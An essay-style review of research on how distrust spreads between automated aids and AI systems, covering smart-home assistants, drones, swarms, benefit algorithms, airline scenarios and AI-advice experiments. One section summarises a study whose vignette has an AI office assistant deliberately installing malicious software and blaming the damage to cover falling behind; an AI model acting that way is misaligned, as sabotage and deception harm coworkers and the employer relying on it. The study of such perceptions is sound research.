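The rise in ratings for the reliable rooms is a contrast effect. Before the fault, participants rated flawless automation only about 45 out of 100, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. Repeated lighting errors in the living room may then have given them a comparison. An aid already rated at 95 could not gain 20 points this way, which may be one reason experimenters have more often found that one aid's failure lowers trust in the others.

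The rise in trust may also be ordinary learning. Participants handed each room over to its automation in about a third of the first 12 trials, so a typical participant had seen each room's automation succeed about four times before giving the first rating. In the next 48 trials, people with one voice handed over each reliable room about half the time and so saw roughly 24 more successes, which should have raised their trust.

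Lopez and colleagues see some merit in this explanation. They still prefer to explain the result by system-wide trust, because opinions of the reliable rooms changed while the rooms' reliability stayed the same. That objection is weak, since the evidence for the rooms' reliability had grown about sevenfold.

Learning explains the four-voice group's results less well. They saw about 17 further successes in each reliable room, yet their trust did not rise at all. A single voice may help people locate the fault. If the same assistant works in three rooms and fails in the living room, the problem is probably in that room, perhaps a bad lamp, and not in the assistant. If every room has its own assistant, the living-room assistant may be incompetent, and people may start to doubt the other three. This is only a guess, but if it is right, separate identities can make a failure look more like a fault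 in the assistants.

Testing a group whose rooms all stayed perfect for the full 60 trials would help to explain the rise in trust. If that group's trust also rose to about 65 with one voice, the rise came from learning. If it stayed near 45, the living room's failures made the other rooms look better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues suggest a similar study, with reliability held constant over a longer period.

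It is unclear whether the number of voices affected use. After the fault, participants as a whole handed over the living room less and the reliable rooms more, and the number of voices made no significant difference to this pattern (p = .295). But on average, the one-voice group's use of the reliable rooms rose from about a third of trials to a half, while the four-voice group's hardly changed. With 41 people in each group and wide variation between them, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

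Different amounts of experience could explain part of the gap in trust between the two groups, because the averages suggest that people with one voice saw several more successes in each reliable room. Lopez and colleagues argue that experience cannot explain the gap because use was similar in the two groups.

The stakes in the task were also very low. Participants had no time limit and no penalty for mistakes, and when an assistant failed they could fix the lights themselves with a slider. They rated their confidence in managing without the automation at over 90 out of 100.

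Even if voices do keep trust separate, designers should use them carefully. Lopez and colleagues see it as an advantage that a company can add voices to a smart home without changing the underlying system, but this could also mislead people. If one program runs the lights in every room, a bug in it may affect them all, and a customer who hears four assistants will be slower to suspect that.

### Human and robot partners

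Lopez and colleagues point to an earlier contrast effect in Ross's dissertation. Participants searched a simulated office building by watching video from robots, looking for things such as terrorists, bombs and unconscious civilians. In one experiment they worked with two agents of unequal reliability, which they believed to be two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. One agent's reliability affected how much participants trusted and relied on the other, and the size and direction of the effect depended on which pair they thought they had.

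People's beliefs about what an agent is can affect whether they judge it separately, even though the colour of a drone did not. This may be because people who think two robots are the same model have a reason to expect the same faults in both, while most people expect different faults from a robot than from a human.

Lopez and colleagues use Ross's result to suggest that human-like features might explain why their participants showed contrast when earlier participants showed pull-down. But their four-voice group had at least as many human-like features and showed no contrast. The low starting ratings seem a simpler explanation, because they left the reliable rooms' ratings plenty of space to rise.

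Ross also found that after an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. Dietvorst and colleagues found nearly the opposite with forecasts, where people gave up on the algorithm more readily than on the human. A designer therefore can't assume that people will be more forgiving of a system's errors if it seems more human.

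### Practice and expertise

Lopez and Pak reviewed this literature in *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?* (2020). Lopez and colleagues report that most of the studies used undergraduates with little experience of the system, and most gave them about an hour to get used to it. Only Lee and Moray's two plant experiments and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) ran over several days, and these three are also among the few in which people kept their trust in each aid separate.

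The plant experiments also differed from the gauge studies in other ways, such as the option of manual control. Lopez and Pak noticed, too, that studies that found system-wide trust tended to give people little freedom in how they used the automation, because of time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. The smart-home results fit this idea, since participants had a lot of freedom and showed no pull-down with either one voice or four. But when Rice and Geels removed the second task from their gauge experiment, distrust still spread.

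Professional expertise is a different matter from practice with particular aids. Foroughi and colleagues recruited military cadets, who may already have known something about such systems, and the cadets still divided their attention evenly between good and bad displays. The fighter pilots are the better case for expertise. They were retired or serving pilots with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, and Dolan reports that they could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Lyons and colleagues titled their paper *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*

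Each pilot observed 24 drones over six missions. Four of these drones made an error, 12 flew beside one that did, and eight flew in missions without errors. If one drone's error pulled down trust in the others, pilots should have trusted the 12 less than the eight. The researchers had planned for 16 pilots but had 13, and repeated ratings from the same pilots don't make up for having fewer pilots.

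The pilots also received feedback that many of the students lacked. Mator and Piper describe how an air battle manager told pilots over the headset about any error they failed to report within 20 seconds. Every pilot therefore knew that a drone had gone wrong, whereas students in the uninformed drone groups had to discover errors for themselves. This feedback may explain some of the apparent effect of expertise. Putting students through the same missions with the same battle manager would help to separate the two.

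Pilots may also be slower to give up on automation. Ross cites an experiment by Riley (1994) in which nearly all the students turned off faulty automation, while almost half of the pilots used it when it failed. Ross attributes this to habit, since pilots use automation all the time at work. Habit can't fully explain the fighter pilots' responses, because they did distinguish the faulty drone from the others, but it may have made them less inclined to lose trust in a drone that was working properly.

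### Swarms

Giving feedback on each machine and naming each machine both assume that a person deals with the machines one at a time. In a robot swarm, the members coordinate with their nearest neighbours, and the operator deals with the group as a whole. In an online study reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how badly a swarm's members had degraded. They found that people were less willing to rely on a more degraded swarm, after controlling for how well the swarm located its targets.

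Some of this caution is reasonable. A swarm that is losing members may fail soon even if it is doing well now, and nobody in the study rated a healthy robot lower because of a broken one. But participants also thought the more degraded swarms were worse at finding targets, which is harder to defend because the analysis had already accounted for actual target-finding. Seeing robots fail seems to have affected how they judged the results. Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show operators both the swarm's performance and its condition, which is the equivalent of feedback for a swarm.

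Neither kind of display would stop an operator from picking up distrust from a colleague. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) examines how trust in autonomous systems passes between the people who work with them.

### How strong the case is for each remedy

Feedback is the remedy with the best support, because the drone experiment compared informed and uninformed people on the same task. Its limits are also the clearest. It brings people's ratings of each aid closer to that aid's record, but does much less to stop them from checking reliable aids or to improve their decisions.

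Experience may do more than feedback to keep trust in each aid separate. People in the plant experiments and the fighter pilots seem to have kept their trust completely separate, which feedback alone never achieved. But the evidence for experience is weaker, because none of these researchers had some people practice longer than others with the same aids.

The case for distinct identities is the weakest of all. Colours, wing shapes and type names made no detectable difference, and voices made a difference only in a task where one aid's failure didn't lower trust in the others. Gauges would be a much better test, since distrust has repeatedly spread between them. An experimenter could give each gauge its own voice and see whether people still trust the gauges that make no errors.

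## Scenario experiments on failures reported of one AI system

Most people learn of an AI failure from the news and have never used the system that failed. Researchers simulate this situation with scenario experiments, in which participants read about a failure and then rate a different system or person. Unlike the operators in the gauge studies, these participants have no information about the second system's past performance.

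### One state's algorithm, then another's

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Nearly all the studies concern government work, such as calculating benefits or checking claims for fraud. Some participants read about an algorithm that failed and then judged another algorithm, while others read the same story about a person and then judged another person.

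In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state recalculated her home care and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated how likely Kentucky's algorithm or employee was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = .36). Longoni and colleagues call this gap algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalize one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than they generalize one person's failure to another person.

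The two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60 percent of the time. Both averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so people had low expectations of Kentucky's employee too.

The gap was about the same size in two more samples. A nationally representative US group read about Britain's Universal Credit benefit and judged an Arkansas system (4.81 against 4.30). People with a background in computing or high technology read about false fraud accusations in Michigan and judged their own state's system (5.30 against 4.78).

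The human versions of these stories are less believable than the algorithm versions. In the Universal Credit story, a single "poorly trained" person pushes people across the United Kingdom into hunger and debt. No country has one clerk calculate everybody's benefits, so readers may have attributed the failure to one very unusual employee, whereas the algorithm story describes the failure of a whole system. A fairer test would compare the algorithm with an office of clerks who all learned from the same faulty manual. If distrust spread just as far after the office's failure, the gap between the human and algorithm stories would come mainly from how much of the agency had failed, rather than from whether a machine was involved.

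### Why an algorithm's failure spreads further

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. People know from experience how much other people vary. If they see algorithms as an out-group whose members are much the same, they will infer more about other algorithms from one algorithm's failure than they would about other people from one person's. In a separate survey, 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.34 for humans and 1.86 for algorithms.

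A larger study measured perceived similarity directly. Its 502 participants read that most of the unemployment benefits calculated by either an algorithm or an employee in Michigan were wrong. Those who read about the algorithm expected more errors from an Arkansas algorithm than those who read about the employee expected from an Arkansas employee (5.44 against 4.77). Participants also thought that algorithms doing this work were more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46, d = .96). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors, and the remaining 0.19 could be due to chance.

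The same study tested a rival explanation, that people might attribute a clerk's mistake to a bad day but an algorithm's to something built in, which another algorithm would be more likely to share. Participants did attribute the algorithm's decision more to internal causes, but this did not explain the gap.

The order of the questions weakens the mediation result. Participants predicted the second failure before they rated similarity, and someone who has just said that Arkansas's algorithm will probably fail like Michigan's has a reason to rate the two as similar.

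Longoni and colleagues experimentally varied how similar the algorithms seemed. In a study of 403 people, some participants also read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". With this statement, the expected error of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64. The expected error of the second person hardly changed (4.39 without the statement, 4.45 with it), and the difference between algorithm and person was no longer significant.

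This is the paper's best evidence that perceived similarity matters. The statement comes close to giving participants the answer, but they also had good reason to transfer less doubt from one system to another once they knew that the systems had little in common.

The result gives weaker support to the idea that people think algorithms are alike because algorithms are outsiders, since an algorithm from a different contractor is still an outsider. People may instead think algorithms are alike because they know that software, unlike clerks, gets copied. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by describing a failure by human outsiders, such as officials in a foreign country. If being an outsider explains the effect, distrust should spread about as far after the officials' failure as after an algorithm's.

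In the similarity study, the gap was much the same for participants who scored high and low on a 16-question test of AI and algorithms (p = .736 for the difference). The average score was about ten. This fits the result for people with a technical background. But the test measured general knowledge, which doesn't tell someone whether Michigan and Arkansas bought the same software.

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalized an AI's errors more broadly than comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

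People who believe that algorithms don't learn would expect a system that failed once to fail again. Longoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021) in which people gave up on an erring algorithm more readily than on an erring human, unless the algorithm could learn. It is less obvious why this belief would make people distrust a different system. Perhaps they imagine that Kentucky's staff would hear about the trouble in Arkansas and take more care, while Kentucky's algorithm would keep working as before. This explanation and the similarity explanation could both be true, since people may think that algorithms are all alike and that none of them learns.

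### When a person makes the final decision

After reading about one algorithm's failure, people expected fewer errors from another algorithm if a person would make the final decision. In a study of 304 people, two groups read that Michigan's algorithm had got most disability benefits wrong, then judged an algorithm in Ohio. The group told that the Ohio algorithm would decide on its own expected a lot of errors (5.39). The group told that it would make an initial calculation and help a person who made the final decision expected far fewer (4.30). A third group, who read about a person's failure and then judged another person, expected about as few (4.60).

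Longoni and colleagues argue that people do not see an algorithm working with a human as an outsider. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the human to catch the mistakes. An experimenter could test this by giving the human a part in the work but no power to change the result. If the human's presence alone makes the system seem less foreign, people should still be more forgiving.

The wording may also have helped, because it made the algorithm with a human decider sound much more attractive than the algorithm on its own. Participants read that the first was "augmented intelligence", which enhances what human intelligence can do, while the second would replace human intelligence.

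In the story, Michigan's algorithm had no human decider, whereas an official made the decisions in Ohio. A human decider could well have prevented Michigan's failure, so readers had good reason to carry over less doubt to the Ohio system. The study also didn't test a case in which a Michigan official signed off on the calculations and most of them were still wrong. Readers might then have decided that the Ohio official was no protection at all.

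### Applying for benefits

People usually cannot choose whether an algorithm or a person handles their claim, but they can choose not to apply. Three of the studies therefore asked participants how likely they would be to use a service in their own state if they needed it. The services were disability benefits, cash assistance for families with children, and help with consumer complaints, one per study. In the last two columns of the table, a higher rating means that people were less willing to apply.

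| Service | Expected errors, algorithm | Expected errors, person | Reluctance, algorithm | Reluctance, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Family assistance | 5.24 | 4.24 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

In all three studies, readers of the algorithm stories were less willing to apply. In the family assistance study, where every participant was pregnant or had a child under 18, the difference was about one point on the seven-point scale (d = .55).

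Expecting more errors explains only part of this reluctance. In the mediation analyses, it accounted for 0.13 of the 0.52-point difference for disability benefits (25 percent), 0.31 of 1.04 for family assistance (30 percent) and 0.19 of 0.80 for consumer complaints (24 percent). The true share may be higher, because a single rating is a rough measure of what people expect. But many participants may also dislike having an algorithm decide their claim, however accurate it is, and that would put them off even if nothing had gone wrong in Michigan.

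In a smaller study that measured trust itself, two hundred people read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for the police in Allegheny County. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if they used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.02 with the person, a difference (d = 1.13) much bigger than in any of the willingness ratings. Here too, some people may object to police using an algorithm on families at all, regardless of what happened in Allegheny County.

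All these answers are about an imagined need. A parent who cannot pay the rent will probably fill in the form no matter who checks it, so actual applications might fall by less than the ratings suggest.

### Do people overgeneralize?

Longoni and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that people "overgeneralize" AI failures, but in the text they say only that people draw negative conclusions about other agencies' systems "perhaps unwarrantedly". The more careful wording is right, because the experiments lack two things needed to support the stronger claim.

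The main comparison had no control group. Every participant read about a failure, by an algorithm or by a person, so the results do not show what anyone thought of Kentucky's algorithm beforehand. Suppose people who read no story would rate Kentucky's algorithm at 4.9 and its employee at 4.2 (invented figures; higher ratings are worse). The Arkansas story would then have raised the algorithm's rating by 0.42 and the employee's by 0.64. The human failure would have spread more distrust, even though the algorithm ended up with the worse rating.

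Longoni and colleagues asked 400 people how uncomfortable they were with new technology, using statements such as "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time". The gap between ratings of the algorithm and the person grew with discomfort, and was statistically significant only for people who scored above 3.17 out of 5. That could mean uncomfortable people spread their distrust more widely, but people who think technology always fails would rate any algorithm poorly, even if they hadn't read about another one failing.

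The experiment in which some participants learned that the algorithms differed is some evidence that the gap was not only general dislike of algorithms, since a sentence about contractors should not have closed a gap of that kind. The sentence lowered the second algorithm's expected error by 0.64 points, so roughly that much probably came from the first algorithm's failure. However, the sentence may have been reassuring in itself, because it made the contractors sound like specialists. Showing it to people who had not read about any failure would settle this.

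The experiments also lack a standard for how much doubt is right. Some is reasonable if the two systems might share a fault. Longoni and colleagues think the systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies either hire various contractors or build their systems themselves. But two states can hire the same contractor, and two contractors can misread a complicated federal rule in the same way. Clerks in both states could misread it too, so some of the doubt about the second employee may also be justified.

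A business example from Longoni and colleagues shows how hard it is to call distrust that spreads from one AI system to others an error. Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored shoppers and wrongly stopped many of them from returning goods. Angry customers brought a class action against Best Buy and several other chains. Longoni and colleagues offer this as a sign that one company's faulty AI can hurt others. But the headline of the news report they cite describes The Retail Equation as a provider to Best Buy, Dick's Sporting Goods and another major chain, so shoppers had good reason to distrust the other chains' refund decisions too.

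The results would have been easier to judge if participants had estimated the second system's error rate as a percentage. Participants in several of the studies learned that 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations are inaccurate, so an estimate near 38 percent would have meant that the failure changed nothing, and 80 percent would have meant that it changed a great deal. A rating of 5.44 on a scale from "unlikely" to "likely" can't be compared with those percentages. Participants also didn't rate the algorithm that failed, so we can't calculate what fraction of their doubt about it carried over to the second system.

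### Sabotage by an office assistant

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included both of these missing measurements. Some participants read a story in which nothing went wrong, and all participants answered questions about both the assistant in the story and its group. The study examined moral spillover, the spread of a moral judgement from one agent to the group it belongs to, so its results concern how immoral people think AIs are rather than how much they trust them. A person may believe that AIs are capable of sabotage and still trust one to add up a column of figures.

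The story describes an office assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the immoral version, it deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can blame the damage when it falls behind. The damage disrupts its coworkers' work, and many employees are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, it downloads ordinary specialised software and everyone keeps working as usual. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and its group were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law after an authority had told them not to.

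In the first study, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human one, and then judged chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people judged all AIs and all humans. The table shows the average immorality ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, first after the neutral story and then after the sabotage. The last column is the rise in the group's rating divided by the rise in the assistant's.

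| Assistant and group | Assistant's rating | Group's rating | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all chatbot assistants | 2.63 → 4.53 | 2.74 → 3.93 | 63% |
| Human, all human assistants | 2.67 → 5.30 | 2.67 → 3.49 | 31% |
| AI named Ezal, all AIs | 2.38 → 5.17 | 2.51 → 3.61 | 39% |
| Human named Ezal, all humans | 2.70 → 5.58 | 4.05 → 4.15 | 3% |

Sabotage by one AI clearly made people think worse of other AIs, and the comparison with the neutral story rules out that their opinion was already this low. In the first study, the damage to chatbots' reputation was not significantly larger than the damage to human assistants' reputation (p = .07). In the second, an AI's sabotage lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while a human's sabotage hardly lowered their opinion of humans in general.

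Manoli and colleagues suggest that human assistants fared badly in the first study because people see them as a narrow, uniform group. That explanation fits poorly with the benefits studies, where state employees who calculate benefits were an equally narrow group but their failures spread less than algorithms' did. The two sets of results may not conflict, since the chatbots' rating rose by 1.19 points and the human assistants' by 0.82, the direction Longoni and colleagues would predict. The last column suggests a clearer difference, with people transferring about twice as large a share of their judgement from the chatbot as from the human. But nobody has tested that ratio for statistical significance, and ratings measure belief only roughly.

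Manoli and colleagues call the result of the second study a double standard, because participants held one AI's bad behavior against all AIs but did not hold one human's against all humans. They think people see AIs as more alike than humans are. But participants may also have learned more from the AI's sabotage because they knew less about AIs beforehand. Everyone has met or heard of thousands of people, some of them dishonest, so they learn nothing new about humanity from one more saboteur. Someone who has used only a handful of AI systems, none of which ever sabotaged anything, does learn something about AIs from the story about Ezal. Manoli and colleagues accept a version of this explanation when they suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral views of AI.

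The ratings fit that explanation quite well. After the neutral story, people already rated the likelihood of immoral behavior at 4.05 for humans in general and only 2.51 for AIs in general. People who read about sabotage by an AI still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally, rating AIs in general at 3.61. The term "double standard" therefore describes how much opinion changed, and it would be misleading as a description of the final ratings.

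Participants also rated how much the group deserved moral concern, for example whether its members should be treated with respect. For AIs in general, this rating fell from 4.28 to 3.65 after the AI's sabotage, while for humans the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This part of the spillover is harder to defend, because one AI's sabotage may be evidence of how other AIs will behave but is not much of a reason to care less about how people treat them.

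The second study gave the assistant a name, widened the group, and asked everyone about both humans and AIs, so it can't show which change protected humans in general. The analysis also excluded about 18 percent of those recruited, mostly because they failed a question on the story or misidentified whether the assistant was human or AI. Those who remained may have been unusually careful readers. Manoli and colleagues did not test why the spillover happens. They suggest that later studies check whether it lasts for weeks or months.

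### Oxygen masks, pilots and airlines

The airline experiments also include a group that reads about no failure, and they measure trust. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In the failure version, an alarm goes off and oxygen masks fall from above the seats. The pilot then explains that the automation that controls the masks has failed and that there is no emergency. Participants rated their trust in that automation, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen at their seat on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

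Trust in all five devices was lower after the failure. For most of the other devices it dropped nearly as far as for the masks, as if a fault in the masks made a fault in the landing gear almost certain. Winter and colleagues call this inference illogical "to some extent", because the devices work independently. The qualification is fair, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear, and passengers have no way to check. They therefore have reason to trust the landing gear less, but not as little as they trust the masks.

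Mehta and Rice (2016), in *System Wide Trust*, gave a similar scenario to 392 people, half in India and half in the United States, and added the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and airline's chief executive to the list. Trust fell in the unrelated devices and in the people. Even with the masks excluded, the failure accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in trust that other factors did not explain. Poor maintenance could justify losing some trust in the maintenance manager, and perhaps in the chief executive who sets the budget, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the flight attendants.

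Mehta and Rice think emotion explains the loss of trust. On a scale from −3 to +3, American participants rated their feelings about the flight at 1.16 without the failure and −1.30 with it. Indian participants rated theirs at 1.03 and −0.51. In three of four mediation analyses, these feelings statistically accounted for the failure's whole effect on trust. In the fourth, which covered Indian participants' trust in the devices, they accounted for part of the effect.

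This doesn't prove that fear caused the drop in trust. A passenger who concludes that the airline skimps on maintenance will, for that reason, both feel worse and trust the landing gear less. An experimenter could test this by telling participants that the masks dropped because of a faulty batch from one supplier, which has no bearing on the rest of the plane. If trust in the landing gear still fell as far, emotion would be the better explanation.

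Distrust also spreads from people to machines. In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people to imagine being on a plane. Participants whose plane suddenly started to descend, and whose pilot then admitted an error, trusted the plane's automated devices less than participants whose pilot made no mistake.

Out-group homogeneity cannot explain that result, because people don't see a pilot and wing flaps as the same kind of thing. Passengers do seem to treat everything on a flight as one system, however. People may therefore group things in at least two ways, by kind and by the organization they belong to. The benefits studies involved two algorithms of the same kind used by different states, whereas the devices and crew on the plane differed in kind but belonged to the same airline. If a company's AI assistant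 failed, another assistant from that company would be close to it in both ways, so distrust might spread between them especially easily.

In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues (2016) surveyed 782 people in the United States and India and found that the effect seen with aircraft also occurs with rental cars.

The spread of distrust isn't limited to machines or to a single company. Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015) reported in *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident* that an accident at one airline reduced trust in all airlines. Longoni and colleagues mention that a scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat made people think less of Wendy's.

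Still, a company's failure may not spread distrust as far as an algorithm's. In another study, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and asked how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to do the same. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. Most participants assumed that humans had made the brand's decisions. Many companies now leave such decisions to AI, and customers who know this may judge other companies more the way these participants judged other algorithms.

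## Experiments in which people use AI advice

In many experiments, people use an AI system and find out whether its answers were right. They know more about the system than people who read about its failure in the news, because they have seen which questions it got wrong, and they may have money at stake on the next one. Nearly all of these experiments use a single AI system. They show how far distrust spreads from one kind of question to another, or from a human expert to the AI that assists the expert. Very few test whether it spreads from one AI system to another.

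### From one algorithm to an unrelated one

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, set out to test whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly makes people avoid unrelated algorithms. Their short conference paper describes a survey experiment in which an algorithm helps participants with several tasks. They propose that distrust spreads through "human-AI collective efficacy", a person's belief in what people and AI can achieve together. Someone whose first attempt at working with an algorithm goes badly may decide that people and AI don't work well together, without forming any opinion of a second algorithm's accuracy.

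Longoni and colleagues offered a different explanation, that their news readers seemed to think algorithms are much alike. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people lose faith in their partnership with an algorithm, telling them that another company built the second algorithm should do little good. They might still accept an algorithm that does the whole job without them.

The paper's abstract doesn't state a result. Biswas and colleagues, who cite the paper, report that participants made forecasts and sorted items with several algorithms, that when one performed poorly they became less willing to use the others, and that collective efficacy helped explain this. Their summary may be inaccurate, because the same passage says that Manoli and colleagues' participants watched AIs in simulated tasks, when they actually read a story. The summary also doesn't give the size of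 the effect, and it reports willingness to use the algorithms rather than actual use.

Hardly any studies from 2025 or 2026 have people use two separate chatbots, make one of them fail, and then record how much people use the other. A simple design would have all participants start with assistant A, which would make serious errors for half of them. They would then switch to assistant B, from another company, and decide on each question whether to take its answer. The difference between the two groups' use of B would directly measure how far distrust had spread. How fast that difference shrank over the session would show how quickly people came to judge B by its own record rather than by their memory of A.

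### From one kind of question to another

The clearest evidence within a single system comes from a betting game. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed each participant 60 questions, one at a time, with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions rested on invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

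The simulated AI was normally right 70 percent of the time, and its confidence scores were generally higher for right answers (45 to 85 percent) than for wrong ones (20 to 55 percent). For one group, the AI got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with scores of at least 70 percent, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. Five right answers with very low scores had a smaller negative effect.

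To test whether distrust spreads, the researchers mixed trivia with maths and limited the confident errors to one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. By the check in the opening section, participants acted as if s were about 0.56, meaning that a little more than half of their loss of confidence carried over to the other kind of question.

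The bets measure participants' confidence in their own judgment, though, not their trust in the AI's answers. Someone who was sure that an answer was wrong should also have bet the full 10 cents. A low bet means that the participant no longer knew what to make of the AI's confidence score. This makes the spread of doubt from maths to trivia questions easier to justify, because the same kind of score appeared beside both, and a 90 percent score that is uninformative for maths may also be uninformative for trivia.

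The length of this caution is harder to justify. In a version with only one kind of question, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. After question 40, people who had seen five such errors judged the AI's answers correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people who had seen none. They had relearned how to read the score but had not regained the confidence to act on it, and bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 for the other group. A correct judgment won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who is right nine times in ten makes the most money by betting all 10 cents every time. Both groups bet too little, and the errors made this worse.

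One confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents, and five by 1.4 cents.

### From one task to the next

In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants worked with one assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and carried about a third of their opinion of it from each task to the next. The researchers also recorded whether participants answered each of the ten questions per task themselves or let the AI answer. Participants saw the correct answer after each question.

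The tasks came in random order, so chance determined how accurate the AI had been on the previous task. That accuracy predicted people's starting belief about the next task, which is partial evidence against the explanation that nothing carried over and some people simply rate everything highly. Once the researchers accounted for people's final rating of the previous task, the AI's actual accuracy didn't improve the prediction. People carried over their impression of the AI, which could differ from its actual performance because they revised their impressions too slowly.

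When the task changed, participants' first new rating, compared with their last one, was 7 to 9 points higher if the new task was travel planning or pictures than if it was grammar. They seem to have combined a general opinion of the assistant with a guess about what it would be good at.

Participants' beliefs about the AI had a small effect on their choices. When they rated the AI 10 points higher, their odds of letting it answer were 17 to 20 percent higher. Combining this with the carry-over between tasks gives a rough estimate of how one task affects use of the AI in the next. Suppose two people are alike except that one finishes the grammar task rating the AI 50 points lower than the other. She should start the next task rating it about 15 points lower. If the other person has a 50 percent chance of letting the AI answer the first question, she has about a 44 percent chance.

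*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. The initial expectation is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but keeping it despite the evidence is the same mistake people made with the gauges, when they continued to doubt aids that had never been wrong.

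### Failures on easy questions

How far distrust spreads after a failure also depends on how easy the question looks. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, which they call human projection.

The assumption works well for judging people. For example, if a strong student gets an easy sum wrong 2 percent of the time and a weak student 20 percent, one such error multiplies the odds that a student is weak by ten. If they fail a hard problem 60 and 90 percent of the time, respectively, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A teacher is therefore right to worry more about the error on the easy sum. But the same reasoning fails for a machine whose errors are unrelated to what people find hard.

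Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It solved 82 percent of them and failed about as often on the easiest problems as on the hardest. They then asked people to estimate the chance that it had solved a particular hard problem, showed them how it had done on another problem, and asked again. About 800 people made these estimates for ChatGPT, and another 231 made them for a randomly chosen person.

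People lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem. Based on the fitted relationship, they lowered their estimates for ChatGPT about 5 points more when it failed a problem that 9 percent of people get wrong than when it failed one that 77 percent get wrong. For a human solver, the difference was about 11 points. People therefore judged the AI's failures by how hard the problems are for humans, but this affected their estimates roughly half as much as it did for a human solver.

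The effect of good performance spreads in the same way. In a second experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether an AI or a random human would solve a maths problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Half the participants worked with a friendly AI called Morgan, and the other half with a "black box" that the researchers described without human references. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

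| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Share choosing it, Morgan | Share choosing it, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, humans for easy ones | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| Humans for everything, or AI for easy problems only | 10.1 or fewer | 11% | 12% |

People who saw Morgan do well on hard problems often let it do the easy ones too, as they might with a clever colleague. As a result, they got only about one fewer answer right out of 20. A person who gave up on the AI entirely because it had failed some easy problems would get more than four fewer right. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard.

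The third experiment looked at real use of Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a website for parents. Staff have checked all its answers in advance, and the software matches each question to one of them. When the match is bad, the parent gets sound advice about something else. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers and then two with useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers that were understandable mix-ups, such as advice on where to install a car seat for someone who had asked which brand to buy. The others saw stranger ones, such as advice on baby food brands in reply to the same question. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds as equally unhelpful.

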